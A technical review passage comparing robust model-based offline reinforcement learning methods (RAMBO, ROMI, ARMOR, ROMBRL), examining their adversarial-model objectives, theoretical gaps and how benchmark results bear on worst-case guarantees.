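The difference of 132 points overstates the contribution of the adversary. For each dataset, the 826 takes the best of three settings, judged by return in the true environment, and one of those settings has λ = 0. That setting won on four of the twelve datasets. A more even comparison keeps the simulated runs at five steps and changes only λ. These are the totals from Rigter and colleagues' detailed results:

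| Robot (four datasets each) | λ = 0.0003 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 290.9 | 176.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 278.4 | 273.1 |
| Walker2d | 170.8 | 234.2 |
| All | 740.1 | 684.2 |

The adversarial updates improve performance a great deal on Hopper, make little difference on HalfCheetah and hurt performance on Walker2d. Results also vary widely between runs. On one Walker2d dataset, the standard deviation over five runs was about 50 points with the updates and 58 without them.

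In *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) varied λ on nine of these datasets. Weights of 0, 0.0003 and 0.005 made no clear difference to value estimates or scores. At 0.05 and 0.1, the value estimates diverged downwards and performance collapsed. The gradient of the adversarial term exploded on two of the nine datasets at 0.05 and on seven at 0.1.

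The first finding is hard to reconcile with the original results. On Hopper's medium-replay dataset, which both groups used, Rigter and colleagues reported scores of 93.5 with λ = 0.0003 and 36.7 with λ = 0. Qiao and colleagues ran RAMBO from a different codebase and for fewer steps, which may explain the difference. If their result is right, the usual setting makes the model barely adversarial, and RAMBO's scores are little evidence about max-min planning. Rigter and colleagues' toy demonstration used a weight of 0.03, a hundred times the usual one.

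The downward divergence suggests that the exact problem may be badly posed for networks like these. The model predicts states and rewards with a normal distribution, which has no lower limit, and nothing constrains it outside the dataset. A policy that ever leaves the data could therefore have a worst-case value of minus infinity. An estimate that diverges toward that value may be a valid lower bound, but it is useless for choosing a policy. RAMBO may work at small λ partly because its inner search is too slow to get close to the worst case.

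### ROMI and its sampled minimum

Qiao and colleagues' replacement, ROMI, limits how bad an outcome the adversary can aim for. It looks at each next state s′ in the dataset, finds the lowest value among nearby states, and wants the model to predict next states of about that value:

```
loss = average over the dataset of  ( average V(predicted next state)  −  min V(s̃) )²

s̃ within ξ of s′
```

Here ξ is a distance between states. The model learns to predict the real transitions, while a second network gives each transition a weight between 0.5 and 2 and adjusts those weights to lower the loss above. The model does not minimize this loss directly, because a state with the right value could still be physically unrealistic.

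Changing the size of the set now has the intended effect. When Qiao and colleagues raised ξ from 0.01 to 10, the value estimates fell with each increase and never diverged. Some of that stability probably comes from how little the adversary can change. The simulators are deterministic, so each recorded state and action has only one outcome, and reweighting the transitions can't teach the model a different one.

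The minimum in the loss is also approximate. ROMI draws ten random states near s′ and takes the lowest value among them, so its estimate can't be below the true minimum. In HalfCheetah, which has a 17-dimensional state, the lowest of ten draws captures on average about a third of the possible drop in value, and the lowest of 30 slightly less than half, if the value falls steadily in one direction and the draws are spread evenly over the ball. Qiao and colleagues chose ten draws after finding similar scores with 10, 20 and 30. By this estimate, all three counts leave the estimated minimum well above the true one, so the similar scores don't show that ten draws are enough. Since V is a differentiable network, a few steps of PGD on the state would probably find lower values with modest extra compute.

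The theory also has a gap. Qiao and colleagues define their uncertainty set by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one model's predictions into another's. They state that the minimum over this set equals the average of the minima over the balls, which can't be true in general. Suppose M̂ always predicts state 0, ξ is 1, and the value is 0 up to a distance of 1 but −10 at a distance of 2. The minimum over the ball is 0. A model that predicts state 0 half the time and the state at distance 2 the other half is in the set, because its predictions have moved by an average of 1, and its expected value is −5. Even an exact minimum over the ball can therefore overestimate the minimum over the uncertainty set.

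ROMI still scored 954 on the twelve datasets, compared with 804 for RAMBO on the same tests. Its designers chose ξ for each dataset by performance. The smallest value, 0.01, worked best on all four Walker2d datasets, while ξ = 1 worked best on three of the four Hopper datasets. RAMBO's results show the same split, so the best amount of pessimism seems to differ between these two robots.

### ARMOR: a guarantee relative to a reference

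A company that wants to replace a working controller may care less about the worst-case return than about not making things worse. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built their method, ARMOR, around that aim. It maximizes the worst-case advantage over a given reference policy:

```
maximize over π:    min [ J(π, M) − J(π_ref, M) ]
                  M in U
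```

The set U now contains the models whose fit to the data is within a fixed margin of the best fit. Choosing π = π_ref gives a difference of zero in every model, so the best worst-case difference is at least zero. If the true environment is in U, the new policy can't do worse there than π_ref.

This holds even for a reference policy that the dataset doesn't cover. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells. The reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end, but the dataset contains only walks to the left. An ordinary pessimistic planner goes left. If the reference policy always goes right, ARMOR's adversary can choose a model with a high reward at the right end, because the reference outperforms the learner by the most in that model. The learner can then match the reference only by going right too.

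In the three-model example, the planner keeps whichever policy is the reference. With B as the reference, A's advantage is 3, 3 and −4, so the planner keeps B. With A as the reference, B's advantage is −3, −3 and 4, so the planner keeps A. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept this dependence and say that the reference policy defines the goal of learning.

The guarantee still depends on a complete inner search. If B is the reference and the search misses the third model, A appears to have an advantage of 3, and the planner switches to a policy that may earn 4 less. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the adversary is too weak. Their implementation also turns the constraint into a penalty with a fixed weight, but it gives the adversary a learning rate 1,000 times the policy's. This lets the inner search adapt further to each change in the policy, though it may still settle on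 a poor local minimum.

### ROMBRL: a policy that anticipates the model

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that RAMBO's alternating updates have no guarantee of converging. In their method, ROMBRL, the policy update takes into account how the worst model will change in response. With θ for the policy's weights and φ* for the weights of the worst model, the full derivative of the return is

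```
dJ/dθ  =  ∂J/∂θ  +  (dφ*/dθ) · ∂J/∂φ
```

RAMBO uses only the first term. ROMBRL also approximates the second, and adjusts the weight on the constraint during training to push the adversary back towards the uncertainty set when it leaves.

By Danskin's theorem, if the model is the unique worst model in a fixed set, the first term is the whole derivative and the second term, the correction, is zero. The correction can therefore matter only while the model is not yet at the minimum. Chen and colleagues compared update rules on only one Walker2d dataset, where the full correction raised the return substantially over plain alternation. This suggests that the inner search was unfinished there, although errors in the approximated second derivatives could also have contributed.

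Chen and colleagues rely on a local convergence result, which requires training to start near an equilibrium and the model to learn much faster than the policy. A model that is worse for the policy than all its neighbours satisfies the definition of equilibrium, even if a far worse one exists elsewhere in the set. They also prove a bound on the policy's shortfall, similar to Uehara and Sun's, but it assumes an exact solution of the max-min problem. They report that two lemmas in Uehara and Sun's analysis of a closely related objective are wrong.

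### Return in the true environment

The main experiments for all four methods measure return in a real simulator, which is only one of the environments that a worst-case claim covers. If the true environment in the three-model example is model 1, the planner with the failed search earns 9 and the exact planner earns 6. The planner with the failed search would therefore rank first on a benchmark in model 1, and it would also rank first in model 2.

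Chen and colleagues also add random noise to every state change, with a standard deviation of 5% of the change. Averaged over nine datasets, RAMBO's score fell from 82.7 to 66.0, while ROMBRL's went from 92.8 to 93.4. This is good evidence that ROMBRL tolerates measurement noise. But the noise isn't chosen to exploit the policy's weak points, so the test is like testing a classifier on random perturbations.

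ARMOR's guarantee is easier to test because it concerns the true environment. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it on 14 datasets, using a near-expert reference policy that took actions outside the data. ARMOR was clearly better than the reference on five datasets and no worse on the other nine, but they counted overlapping confidence intervals as "no worse", a standard that is easy to meet when results are noisy.

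For the other methods, a benchmark can refute a claimed lower bound but not confirm it. If the planner's value estimate exceeds the return the policy then earns, the estimate was not a lower bound. Testing the worst case requires a new search, as it does for agents trained against learned adversaries. The evaluator would train new adversarial models against the finished policy, discard any that no longer fit the data, and report the lowest return among the rest. That return is still only an upper bound on the worst-case return.

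### When the inner minimum is exact

The inner search can't fail when the uncertainty set is a short list of models with few states, because the planner can compute the policy's return in each model and take the lowest, as in the three-model example. The difficulty is then in the outer problem. Rigter (2022) explains in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a finite list rules out dynamic programming, the standard way to build a policy state by state, because a single choice of model applies to all the states.

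Dynamic programming works again if the set is rectangular, which means that the uncertainty about each pair of state and action is independent of all the others. The set also has to be convex, so that any mixture of two allowed predictions is allowed. The worst-case value then satisfies

```
V(s) = max over a of  [ r(s, a)  +  γ ·  min   Σ p(s′)·V(s′) ]
                                    p in P(s, a)
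```

where P(s, a) contains the allowed probabilities of the next states. Suppose it gives each next state a lowest and a highest probability. The minimum is then simple to find: assign every next state its lowest probability, then hand out the remainder to the least valuable states first, up to their limits. Repeating this calculation for all states converges to the exact worst-case value.

A rectangular set can make the planner too cautious, since every probability may take its worst value at once. For example, a route might cross two bridges. The data show that one is sound and the other fails half the time, but not which is which. The route succeeds with probability 0.5 in either case. A rectangular set lets both bridges be bad, which lowers the worst-case probability of success to 0.25. The planner therefore prefers a detour that succeeds with probability 0.4, even though the detour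 is worse whichever bridge is sound. Rigter describes two milder alternatives. One limits how many parameters may take their worst values. The other, minimax regret, minimizes the largest shortfall against the best policy for each model. In the three-model example, the largest shortfall is 4 for A and 3 for B, so minimax regret also selects B, but by a smaller margin.

RAMBO's set is not rectangular, because all situations in the dataset share one average allowance, and its robots have continuous states, which can't be listed in a table. Running the alternating updates on a small problem with a known exact answer could still show how far from the minimum they stop, as exact verifiers did for PGD on small classifiers.

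### Where the comparison with classifiers fails

An unfinished inner search makes the reported worst case too favourable for both classifiers and planners. A classifier's perturbation set consists of images that should all keep their label, so a stronger attack finds only errors that the defender would want to correct. But a planner's uncertainty set may include models that nobody considers plausible. Outside the dataset, RAMBO's set allows an ordinary step to lead to any outcome, however bad. Completing the search over such a set makes the value a sounder lower bound but can make the policy worse. Any test of a stronger planner therefore has to report the worst case and the ordinary return separately.

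The adversarial model is also guided by a less reliable signal than PGD. PGD computes the classifier's loss exactly at every image it tries, and a misclassified image is proof of an error. The adversarial model is updated using an estimated return, so both the direction of its updates and the result it reports can be wrong. In RAMBO's results, some value estimates became unstable even with λ = 0, which removes the adversary. A low estimate doesn't prove anything until someone has run the policy in that model, measured the return, and checked that the model still fits the data.

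Finally, robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 is defined by its perturbation set, so it means the same thing whatever real attackers do. The planner's uncertainty set is a guess about the world, and if it omits the true environment, the lower bound on true return is no longer guaranteed, however good the search is. For example, if the true environment is a fourth model in which B earns 2, and the planner's set leaves it out, exact search still reports a lower bound of 5 even though B earns only 2.

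Enlarging the set makes this less likely but increases pessimism, and theory is little help in choosing the size. Chen and colleagues derive a suitable size for models with normally distributed predictions, but their formula assumes many observations of every state-action pair in the dataset. In data from a robot with continuous states, almost every pair occurs only once.
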